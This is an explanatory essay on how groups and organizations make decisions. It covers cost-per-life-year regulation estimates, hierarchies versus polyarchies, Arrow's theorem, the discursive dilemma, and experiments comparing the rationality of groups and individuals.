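In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that much of this money didn't exist. She pointed out that no agency had even proposed the most expensive measure on the list, controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the second study, the government had put only 11 into effect. Yet Tengs said the study had assumed no implementation for just 20 of its 185 measures,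 so it must have treated at least 59 environmental measures that never took effect as if someone was already paying for them. Tengs replied that experts she had consulted said some firms might have taken such steps voluntarily. Heinzerling found it hard to believe that many firms would choose to spend so much for so little benefit.

This is a serious problem for the estimate, because the exchange-rate test applies only to what a decision maker does. A hospital administrator who turns down a treatment at $99 billion per year of life is doing what a consistent administrator should. The list of 587 measures shows how widely the prices on offer vary, but it can't show the variation in what the government pays. The objection probably matters less for medicine, where Tengs and Graham found over half of the possible gain.

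Heinzerling also argued that the measure leaves out things people care about. Cutting pollution may prevent non-fatal illnesses or protect rivers and wildlife, but a study that counts only years of life omits these benefits. Counting years rather than lives also favours saving a child over saving a pensioner, which not everyone accepts. And some people think a government should spend more to protect them from risks that others impose than from risks they choose themselves, such as smoking.

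Any of these values could justify paying more per year of life in one programme than in another. But someone can always find an omitted value to excuse a difference. The defence is more convincing if the government pays similar amounts where the omitted value is the same. If it pays ten times as much to prevent a cancer death from one water pollutant as from another, and the victims are equally old and equally unable to avoid exposure, neither wildlife nor consent is likely to explain the difference.

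The US government does not set one value for preventing a death across all its agencies, and some laws forbid agencies to consider costs when they set health standards. But some departments have set their own value. The Department of Transportation publishes a single value that its analysts use for roads, railways and aircraft.

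## Can an organization be more reliable than its members?

Consistent prices and budgets are of limited use to a company whose managers mistake bad projects for good ones. Having more people judge each project can reduce such mistakes, but how much it helps depends on what the company does when they disagree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

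John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) dealt with a similar problem in machines. If three components each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But the part that counts the votes can also fail, and if it does so 1% of the time, the machine is slightly worse than a single component. Von Neumann's solution was to replace each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and to add units that repeatedly correct wires that differ from the majority. As Gacs (1989) explains in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, this method can replace N reliable parts with a number of unreliable ones that grows only in proportion to N log N. Replacing a million reliable parts would then take about 2,000 times as many unreliable parts as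 replacing a thousand, although the circuit is 1,000 times as large.

The Marquis de Condorcet had applied similar arithmetic to people in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. When members are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. But if members are right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

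### One approval or two

The jury theorem treats all wrong answers alike, but a company that reviews projects can either reject a good one or approve a bad one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) showed that how a company arranges its reviewers affects these two errors differently.

In what they called a hierarchy, a lower office reviews each project and passes on only those it approves, so a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, so one approval is enough. An inventor faces a hierarchy inside a large company, and a polyarchy when she can take her idea from one company to the next. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, its chances are:

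hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The last column below shows the average number of mistakes each design makes on 100 good projects and 100 bad ones.

| Design | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 45 |
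| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 55 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 32 |

Compared with a single reviewer, the hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, and the polyarchy approves more of both. Only the majority approves more good projects and fewer bad ones. This works because each reviewer approves more than half of the good projects and less than half of the bad ones. If reviewers approved 60% of bad projects, a majority of three would approve 65% of them.

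The majority also needs more reviews. If reviewing stops as soon as the outcome is certain, it averages 2.37 reviews per project, compared with 1.55 for the hierarchy and 1.45 for the polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz later worked out, in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, when reviews are costly.

### When each design wins

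Leaving aside the cost of reviews, suppose good and bad projects are equally common, a good project earns $1 million and a bad one loses L million. For each pair of one good and one bad project, the company earns on average, in millions:

hierarchy: 0.64 − 0.09L

polyarchy: 0.96 − 0.51L

majority: 0.896 − 0.216L

The polyarchy is best if a bad project loses less than about $220,000, the majority if it loses between that and about $2 million, and the hierarchy if it loses more. A company choosing cheap experiments may well be below the lower threshold, while one choosing sites for nuclear power stations is probably above the upper one. If a bad project loses more than about $7.1 million, even the hierarchy of two loses money on average.

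The two thresholds are the same if the hierarchy and the polyarchy also have three reviewers. A project that two of three reviewers approve is about twice as likely to be good as bad, so the company should accept it unless a bad project loses more than about twice what a good one earns.

Sah and Stiglitz used similar reasoning for two reviewers. The hierarchy and the polyarchy treat a project differently only if it gets a mixed review, which happens to 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If a fraction a of all projects are good, the polyarchy's advantage per project is

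0.32a − 0.42(1 − a)L

When half the projects are good, the polyarchy beats the hierarchy if a bad project loses less than about $760,000. When only a tenth are good, the limit falls to about $85,000.

This suggests that companies should use hierarchies when most ideas are bad, but Sah and Stiglitz found the conclusion can reverse if reviewers adjust their standards. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check the projects it approves and that another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. In the example, half of all projects are good, but only 22% of those rejected by one reviewer are. Each firm therefore demands stronger evidence than an office in a hierarchy would. In one case they solved, with equal gains and losses and a simple distribution of errors, the polyarchy earned more when fewer than half the projects were good. Reviewers in both systems were already stricter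 to guard against bad projects, and the polyarchy also gave good projects a second chance.

A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. That fits the example, where majority rule is best over a wide range of costs.

Design also affects how consistent a company is. If one division requires two approvals and another requires one, the same good project has a 64% chance of approval in the first division and a 96% chance in the second, even if all the reviewers apply the same standard. A hierarchy can also make decisions less repeatable. Two separate hierarchies of two would disagree about the same good project 46% of the time, compared with 32% for two single reviewers and 19% for two majorities of three.

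### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same bad forecast, three reviewers are no better than one, and every design approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

Partial independence brings part of the benefit. If the reviewers all share one opinion half of the time and judge independently the other half, a majority of three approves 84.8% of good projects and 25.8% of bad ones, which is half the improvement over a single reviewer that full independence would give. Larger committees help only up to a point. Even a thousand members would approve about 90% of good projects and 15% of bad ones, because half of the time they would still be no better than one person.

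Organizations cause some of their members' shared errors by giving them the same decision premises, such as a common checklist. The checklist may still be worthwhile if it makes each reviewer much more accurate. A ship's navigation team makes its bearings partly independent by taking them on three different landmarks, since three bearings on the same lighthouse would not reveal that the chart shows it in the wrong place.

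Many layers of review are wasteful whether or not the reviewers are independent. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) gives the example of Procter & Gamble, where new product proposals often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each of 40 reviews independently passed 95% of good proposals, only 13% of them would survive. The real figure was probably higher because the reviewers had similar opinions, but then many of the reviews added little.

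### A test on mutual funds

Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on 609 American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks. He sorted the funds by how they chose stocks, using descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. In 324 funds one manager chose the stocks, in 233 several managers had to agree, and in 52 several managers could each buy stocks independently.

The funds made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock on a list of stocks the fund might have bought. He also counted it as a mistake if the fund failed to buy a stock that did better than that average. To score each fund, he compared its mistakes with those of 100,000 random portfolios with the same number of stocks from the same list.

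Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, while those whose managers had to agree bought 15.9. Csaszar describes the difference as 30 to 50%, depending on the statistical controls, but the coefficients in his regressions imply 72 to 91%. Funds with independent managers also missed fewer good stocks, by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, and bought more bad ones, by 0.15 to 0.18. Funds with one manager fell in between on both kinds of mistake, though they did not differ significantly from those that required agreement.

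Csaszar estimated that reducing the first kind of error by 0.15 standard deviations would raise a fund's annual return from 10% to 11.3%. But the extra bad purchases cancelled out this gain, and no type of fund's total error differed significantly from that of random picking.

The results fit the theory, but they support it less strongly than they seem to, because some funds with independent managers had given each manager one part of the portfolio to fill. In one fund, three firms each picked ten stocks. Such a fund may buy more stocks because of its instructions, whether or not anyone gives rejected stocks a second chance.

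The comparison with random portfolios causes another problem. When the number of purchases is fixed, buying one more good stock means buying one fewer bad one. A fund can therefore score better than random on one error and worse on the other mainly by choosing stocks with unusually large gains and losses. Csaszar controlled for how strongly each fund moved with the market, but that does not measure how volatile its new purchases were. Managers who had to agree may have vetoed volatile stocks. That would be an effect of structure, but not quite the one Sah and Stiglitz described.

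The study also can't show whether several judges are more accurate than one, since none of the three types of fund did measurably better than chance. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports more encouraging results from a study by Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia. They found that teams whose members had a more equal say tended to earn higher returns and pick stocks more skilfully than hierarchical teams. But sharing decisions may not be the cause, since better-run fund companies may also be more likely to do it.

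### Passing hard problems up

A hierarchy can check people's work. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models another benefit, saving on training. In the model, workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rarer or harder ones.

Suppose each mechanic in a garage gets one faulty car a day and can repair 80% of faults, while the chief mechanic can repair 98%. She spends two hours on each problem the others bring her, so she can handle four in an eight-hour day. Each mechanic needs her once every five days on average, so she can help 20 mechanics. Together, the 21 of them repair 19.6 cars a day, while 21 ordinary mechanics working alone would repair 16.8. If all 21 knew as much as the chief, they would repair 20.6, but the garage would have to train 20 more experts to gain one more car a day.

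This works only if the mechanics learn the common faults. If they could repair only the rarest 20%, they would pass on the other 80%, and the chief would have time for only five mechanics.

Passing problems up causes delay. With 20 mechanics the chief has just enough time on average, but faults don't arrive evenly, so cars pile up on busy days and she has no spare time to catch up. Under the simplest assumptions of queueing theory, a car that needs her takes half a day on average if she supports 10 mechanics, a day and a quarter if she supports 16, and two and a half days if she supports 18. Teaching those 18 mechanics to repair 90% of faults themselves would reduce the average to less than half a day. Some problems can't wait even that long, so the firefighter at the bottom of the stairs has to judge for herself whether they will hold.

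Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that empirical research has confirmed many of the main predictions of such models, though they describe the evidence as still at an early stage. Garicano helped create the theory they are reviewing.

The arrangement also depends on workers knowing when they need help. A mechanic who wrongly thinks he has fixed the brakes will not ask the chief, however much she knows about them. To catch the mistake, the garage needs someone else to inspect the car, preferably someone who would not make the same one.

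## Can consistent people make an inconsistent group?

A majority of three reviewers can be more accurate than any one of them when a question has only two possible answers and one is right. When a group has to rank three or more options, or answer several connected questions, voting can make it less consistent than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic example in 1785, along with his jury theorem.

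### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a factory and rank the candidates like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Aberdeen | Bristol | Cardiff |
| Director 2 | Bristol | Cardiff | Aberdeen |
| Director 3 | Cardiff | Aberdeen | Bristol |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer Aberdeen to Bristol, directors 1 and 2 prefer Bristol to Cardiff, and directors 2 and 3 prefer Cardiff to Aberdeen. Whichever site the board chooses, a majority prefers another. Like the job candidate in the dean's office, the board might pay for every swap and end up where it started, even though each director has a coherent ranking.

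Of the 216 possible combinations of the directors' rankings, 12 produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one about 5.6% of the time. Cycles are much harder to avoid when people divide money. Suppose the heads of three divisions vote on how to split $90 million, and each wants as much as possible. A 60-30-0 split loses to 0-60-30, which loses to 30-0-60, which loses to 60-30-0. Even an equal split loses to 45-45-0. Every split loses to some other because two divisions can always vote to take money from the third.

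Committees usually avoid endless rounds of voting by fixing an agenda. They vote on two options, put the winner against the third and then stop. If the board starts with Aberdeen against Bristol, Aberdeen wins and then loses to Cardiff. With these rankings, whichever site enters last wins, so a chair who knows what the directors want can choose the site by choosing the order. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options differ in several respects, a chair can usually move the group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes.

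This assumes that members vote for what they prefer in each round. Director 1, who likes Cardiff least, could vote for Bristol in the first round. Bristol would then win both rounds, and he would get his second choice instead of his last. A fixed agenda produces a decision, but it gives the chair power and everyone else a reason to vote insincerely. Two committees with identical members could choose different sites if their chairs used different voting orders.

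Majority voting doesn't produce a cycle if the members disagree along a single line. Suppose a board is deciding how much to spend on safety, and each director prefers amounts closer to his or her own ideal. Then the middle director's ideal amount beats every other amount in a majority vote.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way of combining rankings, and the economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a good method might meet:

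1. It works whatever rankings the members have.
2. It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.
5. How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are more than two options.

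In the proof, a set of members is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The whole board is decisive, by the third condition. Suppose directors 1 and 2 are decisive together, and the directors have the rankings in the table. Directors 1 and 2 both prefer Bristol to Cardiff, so the board must too. If the board ranks Aberdeen level with Bristol or higher, it must also rank Aberdeen above Cardiff, as only director 1 does. If it ranks Bristol above Aberdeen, it does what only director 2 does. Either way, one director prevails over the other two on a pair of sites, and by the fifth condition he will prevail whenever the three divide the same way over that pair.

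A director who prevails on one pair of sites will prevail on every pair. Suppose director 1 prevails on Aberdeen against Cardiff. He ranks Aberdeen first, Cardiff second and Bristol third, while the other two directors both put Cardiff first. The board ranks Aberdeen above Cardiff because he does, and Cardiff above Bristol because everyone does, so it must also rank Aberdeen above Bristol, however the others rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make him a dictator. On a larger board, the first argument reduces any decisive set to a smaller one until only one person is left.

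The simplest way to get a coherent ranking is to let one person decide, as many firms do. But everyone else's preferences then count only when the boss cares about them or is indifferent between the options.

A firm can instead give up the fifth condition and score the options. Suppose three of five directors rank Aberdeen first, Bristol second and Cardiff third, while two rank Bristol first, Cardiff second and Aberdeen third. In a head-to-head vote, Aberdeen beats Bristol by three to two. But if a first place earns two points and a second place one, Bristol gets 7 points and Aberdeen 6. Bristol's supporters can therefore win by adding Cardiff to the list, even though no director ranks it first.

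Relaxing the second condition a little doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the only methods left give power to a set of members who can each veto any change in the ranking. This protects those members, but if they often disagree, the firm would rarely prefer one option to another.

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to have a ranking, since a group is not a person. Arrow later answered that a ranking makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. That is a good answer for a firm, where one committee often draws up a shortlist and another chooses from it. Without a stable ranking, the choice can depend on how somebody divided the options.

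Arrow also excluded information about how strongly people prefer things, because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. This exclusion matters less for a firm whose only goal is money. If one site would earn the engine division $5 million more and the boat division $1 million less, head office can add up the figures without a vote. But it has to trust the divisions' figures, and the method doesn't work for goals that nobody has priced.

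### Three judges and a contract

Groups also have to form judgments, and these can contradict each other even when no member's do. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court of three judges that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and only then. The judges think as follows:

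| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities find that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. He loses if the court votes only on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

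They proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. No method can always give the group complete and consistent judgments if it must work with any consistent judgments from the members, count all members equally, and treat all propositions the same way. In this case, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there wasn't both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters, so the method must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, a court that has to take a position on everything also contradicts itself, because it holds that there was no contract and no breach, but that there were both.

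The requirement to treat all propositions alike is the easiest to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court that votes on the premises gives it up, which also affects the court's accuracy. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. When the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gets the right result about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the conclusion. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly finds him liable 9% of the time, compared with 7%. So the better procedure depends partly on whether it is worse to clear a defendant who is liable or to find one liable who isn't.

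Premise-by-premise voting produces a worse result in List and Pettit's other example. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, and the company buys a guard that all three owners voted against. A court may be justified in overriding its members' conclusions because it owes the losing side a consistent set of reasons, but it is harder to see why three people should spend their own money on something none of them wants.

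A group can also restore consistency by requiring larger majorities. With three propositions, it could accept only those that more than two thirds of its members believe. Fewer than a third of the members would reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member would believe all of them. Since that member is consistent, the accepted propositions can't contradict each other. But on a court of three, this rule requires unanimity, and the judges in this case don't all agree on any proposition.

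### Can a group be an agent?

Earlier decisions can serve as premises for later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose one member wants only the tax cut, another wants only the defence spending, and a third wants both and would cut other spending to pay for them. Majorities support both promises but oppose the spending cuts, so the party's budget doesn't balance.

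The party can treat its promises as binding and make the spending cuts, although two of the three members oppose them. But if it had promised in January to protect other spending and in June to increase defence spending, it would have had to give up the tax cut. A group that binds itself to earlier decisions stays consistent, but the order in which it considers questions then determines its policy. It may also be unable to correct a mistake unless it can reopen an old decision and work out what else has to change.

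List and Pettit argue that to pursue a purpose rationally, a group has to override its members' majority view on some questions. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group organized in this way can be an agent in its own right. To predict what the party will do about other spending, one needs to know its members' views on that question and also what the party has already committed itself to, much as one would need to know a person's earlier commitments.

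One objection to group agents is that individual people do everything a group is said to do. Somebody has to notice that the budget doesn't add up, and members have to accept a result they voted against. An observer who knew all the votes and the party's rules could predict its decision without mentioning a group agent. List and Pettit can reply that a person's decisions could likewise be predicted from their brain cells without mentioning the person, but party members, unlike brain cells, have purposes of their own and can leave. Consistency alone also can't make a group a separate agent, because a company that adopts all its owner's judgments is consistent too.

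Choosing the premises is also a problem, because List and Pettit accept that no proposition is inherently a premise or a conclusion. A judge who is sure that the defendant isn't liable could reason backwards that there was no valid contract or no breach. Whoever decides which questions the group votes on can therefore influence its verdict, as a chair can by setting the agenda. If a manager picks the questions to get the answer she wants, the group may be consistently pursuing her purpose rather than its own.

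### Patient and impatient partners

Even a group that averages its members' preferences, without voting, can be inconsistent over time. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is what a dollar a year from now is worth to someone today. Suppose two partners have yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and their firm chooses whatever they value most on average. Offered $10 now or $14 in a year, they compare 10 with 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 and take the $10. Offered $10 in year five or $14 in year six, they compare

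10 × (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵)/2 ≈ 3.11

14 × (0.5⁶ + 0.9⁶)/2 ≈ 3.83

and decide to wait for the $14. But when year five arrives, they face the first choice again and take the $10.

Neither partner ever changes their mind. The impatient one always prefers $10 to $14 a year later, because she values the later payment at $7. The patient one values it at $12.60, so he always prefers to wait. When they plan five years ahead, the impatient partner values that money at about 3 cents on the dollar, so she has little at stake and her partner's preference prevails. In year five she has much more at stake, and her preference prevails. A firm run like this could repeatedly plan to invest and then pay out the cash instead.

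Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if a group's members differ at all in patience, any method of group choice that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one member must be time inconsistent. In their laboratory experiments, fewer than 2% of people who chose on behalf of such a group were consistent.

The partners could agree to use a discount factor of 0.7 for everything, much as a firm uses one hurdle rate. That would be consistent, but it would sometimes go against them both. Consider three plans, with payments in millions of dollars:

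| Plan | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 105 | 0 | 52.50 | 73.50 | 94.50 |
| Y | 12 | 60 | 38 | 51.50 | 72.62 | 96.78 |
| Z | 35 | 0 | 75 | 53.75 | 71.75 | 95.75 |

Both partners prefer plan Z to plan X, but a firm with a discount factor of 0.7 chooses X over Z. Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If a third partner with a discount factor of 0.7 joins, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which is Condorcet's cycle again. The new partner has the middle discount factor but doesn't settle every vote, since the other two outvote him when the choice is between X and Z.

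Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv assume a group evaluates the future in the same way every year. A group can be consistent if its members' weights change. Each member's weight has to shrink in proportion to their discount factor, so the impatient partner's weight would fall from 50% to about 5% after five years. The firm would then wait for the $14, as planned. Changing the weights this way amounts to binding the partners to their original plan.

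They defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends her share much faster than Bertha. A planner who gave them equal weight again at 70 would want to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which seems unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed spending her own share.

The argument works well for two partners who sign an agreement and stay, but less well for a large company, whose directors in year five may never have agreed to the plan. Millner and Heal themselves think it may be more realistic to treat each year alike when decisions pass from one generation to the next. A long-term contract or a protected research budget can hold a firm to its plan whoever is in charge, but it also makes the plan harder to abandon if it turns out badly.

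### Agreeing for opposite reasons

John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result in 1955, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain and extend. Suppose that each member maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

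U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's problem because it accounts for how strongly people prefer things, measured by the risks they would take to get them.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the earlier example, one plan is worth 10 to the engineers and 2 to the sales staff, and the other is worth 4 and 7. If the weights add up to one, the first plan is better when the engineers' weight is above 5/11, or about 45%. A firm that uses the same weights for every decision will be coherent.

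Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves no room for fair procedures. If two equally deserving employees want the same promotion and have equal weight, the firm must be indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing one of them, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

The result also depends on shared beliefs. When members disagree about probabilities, a group can combine their beliefs into one forecast and their values into one objective, then choose the best option. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that such a group can always respect unanimous preferences only if it takes its beliefs from one member, regardless of what the others believe. Philippe Mongin found a similar conflict in 1995.

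Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Both want the duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. But if the group averages their beliefs and gives each an even chance, the duel is worth −2 to each of them. By combining beliefs and values separately, the group therefore rejects an option that both men want. The same could happen in a firm if two division heads support merging their divisions because each is sure that he will run the combined division.

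Unanimity of this kind is a poor reason to fight a duel or merge two divisions, since at least one of the people in favour is badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They proved that the group can then use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their values. Under this rule, the group sometimes overrules all its members, who may reasonably question its right to do so.

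Averaging beliefs causes another problem, because a firm's forecast can depend on whether its executives average their beliefs before or after updating on news. An example from Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) can be applied to two executives. One thinks three outcomes have probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the other thinks 15%, 15% and 70%. The averages are 50%, 10% and 40%. If they then learn that the third outcome is impossible, updating the averages raises the probability of the first outcome to 83%. If each executive updates before they average, it rises only to 72%.

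Dietrich shows that a group can avoid this by using geometric averages. Here, that means multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The first outcome then comes to 80% in either order. However, if one executive considers an outcome impossible, the firm has to treat it as impossible too, even if his colleague considers it likely.

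A firm can avoid having to combine people's beliefs if everyone accepts an official forecast before they discuss what to do. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, and the firm only has to decide how much weight to give each person's goals. But the forecast can be wrong, as when the purchasing clerk ordered bolts based on a forecast of 50 boxes a week and the factory needed 80.

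## Do groups decide more rationally than individuals in experiments?

Voting theorems show how groups of consistent people can go wrong, but not how often they do. Economists and psychologists have studied what groups actually do by giving the same tasks to individuals and small groups. Whether the groups do better depends partly on the comparison used.

### Better than whom?

Suppose 40% of people can solve a puzzle alone, and a researcher gives it to groups of three. If the members worked separately and took a majority vote, they would get it right 35% of the time, because at least two of them would have to solve it. But 78% of the groups would include someone who could solve it. If 60% of groups solve the puzzle after talking, they do better than both their average member and a vote without discussion. They still do worse than their best members, since at least 18% of groups fail even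 though someone in the group could have solved the puzzle alone.

Each comparison answers a different practical question. Managers who would otherwise give the job to whoever is free should compare the group with its average member. If they know who the best member is, they should compare the group with that person. If they want to know whether a meeting is worth holding, they should compare the group with the same people voting by email.

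Groups usually beat their average member, and sometimes even their best one, on puzzles with a right answer, according to *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012). They do especially well when people recognize the answer as soon as someone says it. In the *Effort and Performance* experiments, groups that could talk did as well as their best member would have done alone, while people who shared the earnings but couldn't talk made less effort. In a more demanding design, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested people alone and then put each of them in several randomly chosen teams. This lets them see whether a team does better than expected from its members' individual scores, and which members are responsible.

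### Games against other players

Most of the economists' experiments use games, in which each player's earnings also depend on what others do. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to play as standard game theory predicts. Kugler and her coauthors reached the same conclusion from about 25 years of research.

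In one of the games, called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. But if everyone works that out and picks 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter had groups and individuals play several rounds. Both started with similar numbers, but the groups moved towards zero faster.

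When groups and individuals played against each other, groups earned more because they were better at predicting what the others would choose. These earnings are better evidence of rationality than a low number is, since a player who picks zero when the average is 30 loses to one who picks 20.

In the trust game, one player gets, say, $10 and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends everything and gets half back, both end up with $15. But a selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expects this will send nothing, and the two will have $10 between them instead of $30. Individuals typically send about half.

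Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) summarizes the evidence as showing that groups send less and return less than individuals, but the results of particular experiments are more mixed. James Cox found in 2002 that groups returned less but sent about as much as individuals. Kugler and three colleagues found in 2007 that groups of three sent less but returned only slightly less. Those groups also expected to get less back, so they may have sent less out of distrust rather than greed.

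### When both sides play well and lose

Suppose two departments can each share their data with the other. Sharing costs a department $1,000 in staff time and is worth $3,000 to the other department. If both share, each gains $2,000. But each department saves $1,000 by not sharing, whatever the other does, and if both therefore refuse, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in nearly all the experiments that Kugler and colleagues review, groups cooperated less often than individuals did.

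Psychologists have several explanations: members support each other in being greedy, they expect another group to be greedy too, and nobody has to take personal responsibility. In an experiment by Paul Morgan and Scott Tindale, a single member who wanted to defect persuaded the rest of the group more than half the time.

This could be a serious problem for organizations, which consist largely of groups that deal with other groups. If each department looks after its own interests better than any of its members would, the firm as a whole may lose money. But real departments have a common boss and must keep working with each other, which should make cooperation easier than in a one-off game between strangers.

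When the players' interests coincide, groups can achieve better results for everyone than individuals do. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Sutter had individuals and teams play six games in which all the players gain by coordinating on the same choice. The teams coordinated better and earned more.

The evidence that auctions are another exception looks weak. Kugler and colleagues say that groups do worse in auctions because they get carried away and bid more than the prize is worth. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, describe two of the same experiments more cautiously. In one, winning groups overbid significantly more than individuals in only one of four versions. In the other, groups made losses more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an experiment about company takeovers, groups were better than individuals at avoiding overpaying.

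Game theorists usually assume that players reason well and are selfish, so groups can come closer than individuals to game theory's predictions by reasoning better or by being more selfish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Groups of three asked for about 10 percentage points more than individuals did. The difference may come from greed, better reasoning or both, but it is weak evidence about coherence, because someone who cares how much money others get can always offer half and still rank outcomes consistently.

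### Mistakes that one member can point out

Choices between lotteries are a more direct test of coherence. In an experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, 156 students in Rotterdam faced choices like this one:

| | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €35 | €30 | €5 | €5 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €35 | €35 | €10 | €5 | €0 |

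With the amounts set out like this, B is clearly better, because it pays at least as much as A in every column and more in two of them. Economists say that B stochastically dominates A. The students saw the amounts in a different order, which made A look attractive because it seemed to offer two large prizes instead of one, and most of them chose it.

The students chose alone, then in most sessions as groups of three, and then alone again. The researchers calculated how each group would have voted if its members had repeated their first choices. Among students whose groups later had to decide unanimously, 31.5% of the first individual choices were right. Majority votes based on those choices would have been right 22.2% of the time, but the real groups were right 48.9% of the time.

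So discussion improved the groups' choices. Baillon and colleagues also credit the voting procedure with part of the improvement, but this seems inconsistent with their own simulated votes, which were worse than the individual choices. Practice explains some of the gain, since students who never joined a group improved from 42.6% to 48.7%. But groups improved more than these students only if somebody mentioned that one lottery was at least as good as the other in every case, and members of those groups continued to choose better when they were alone again.

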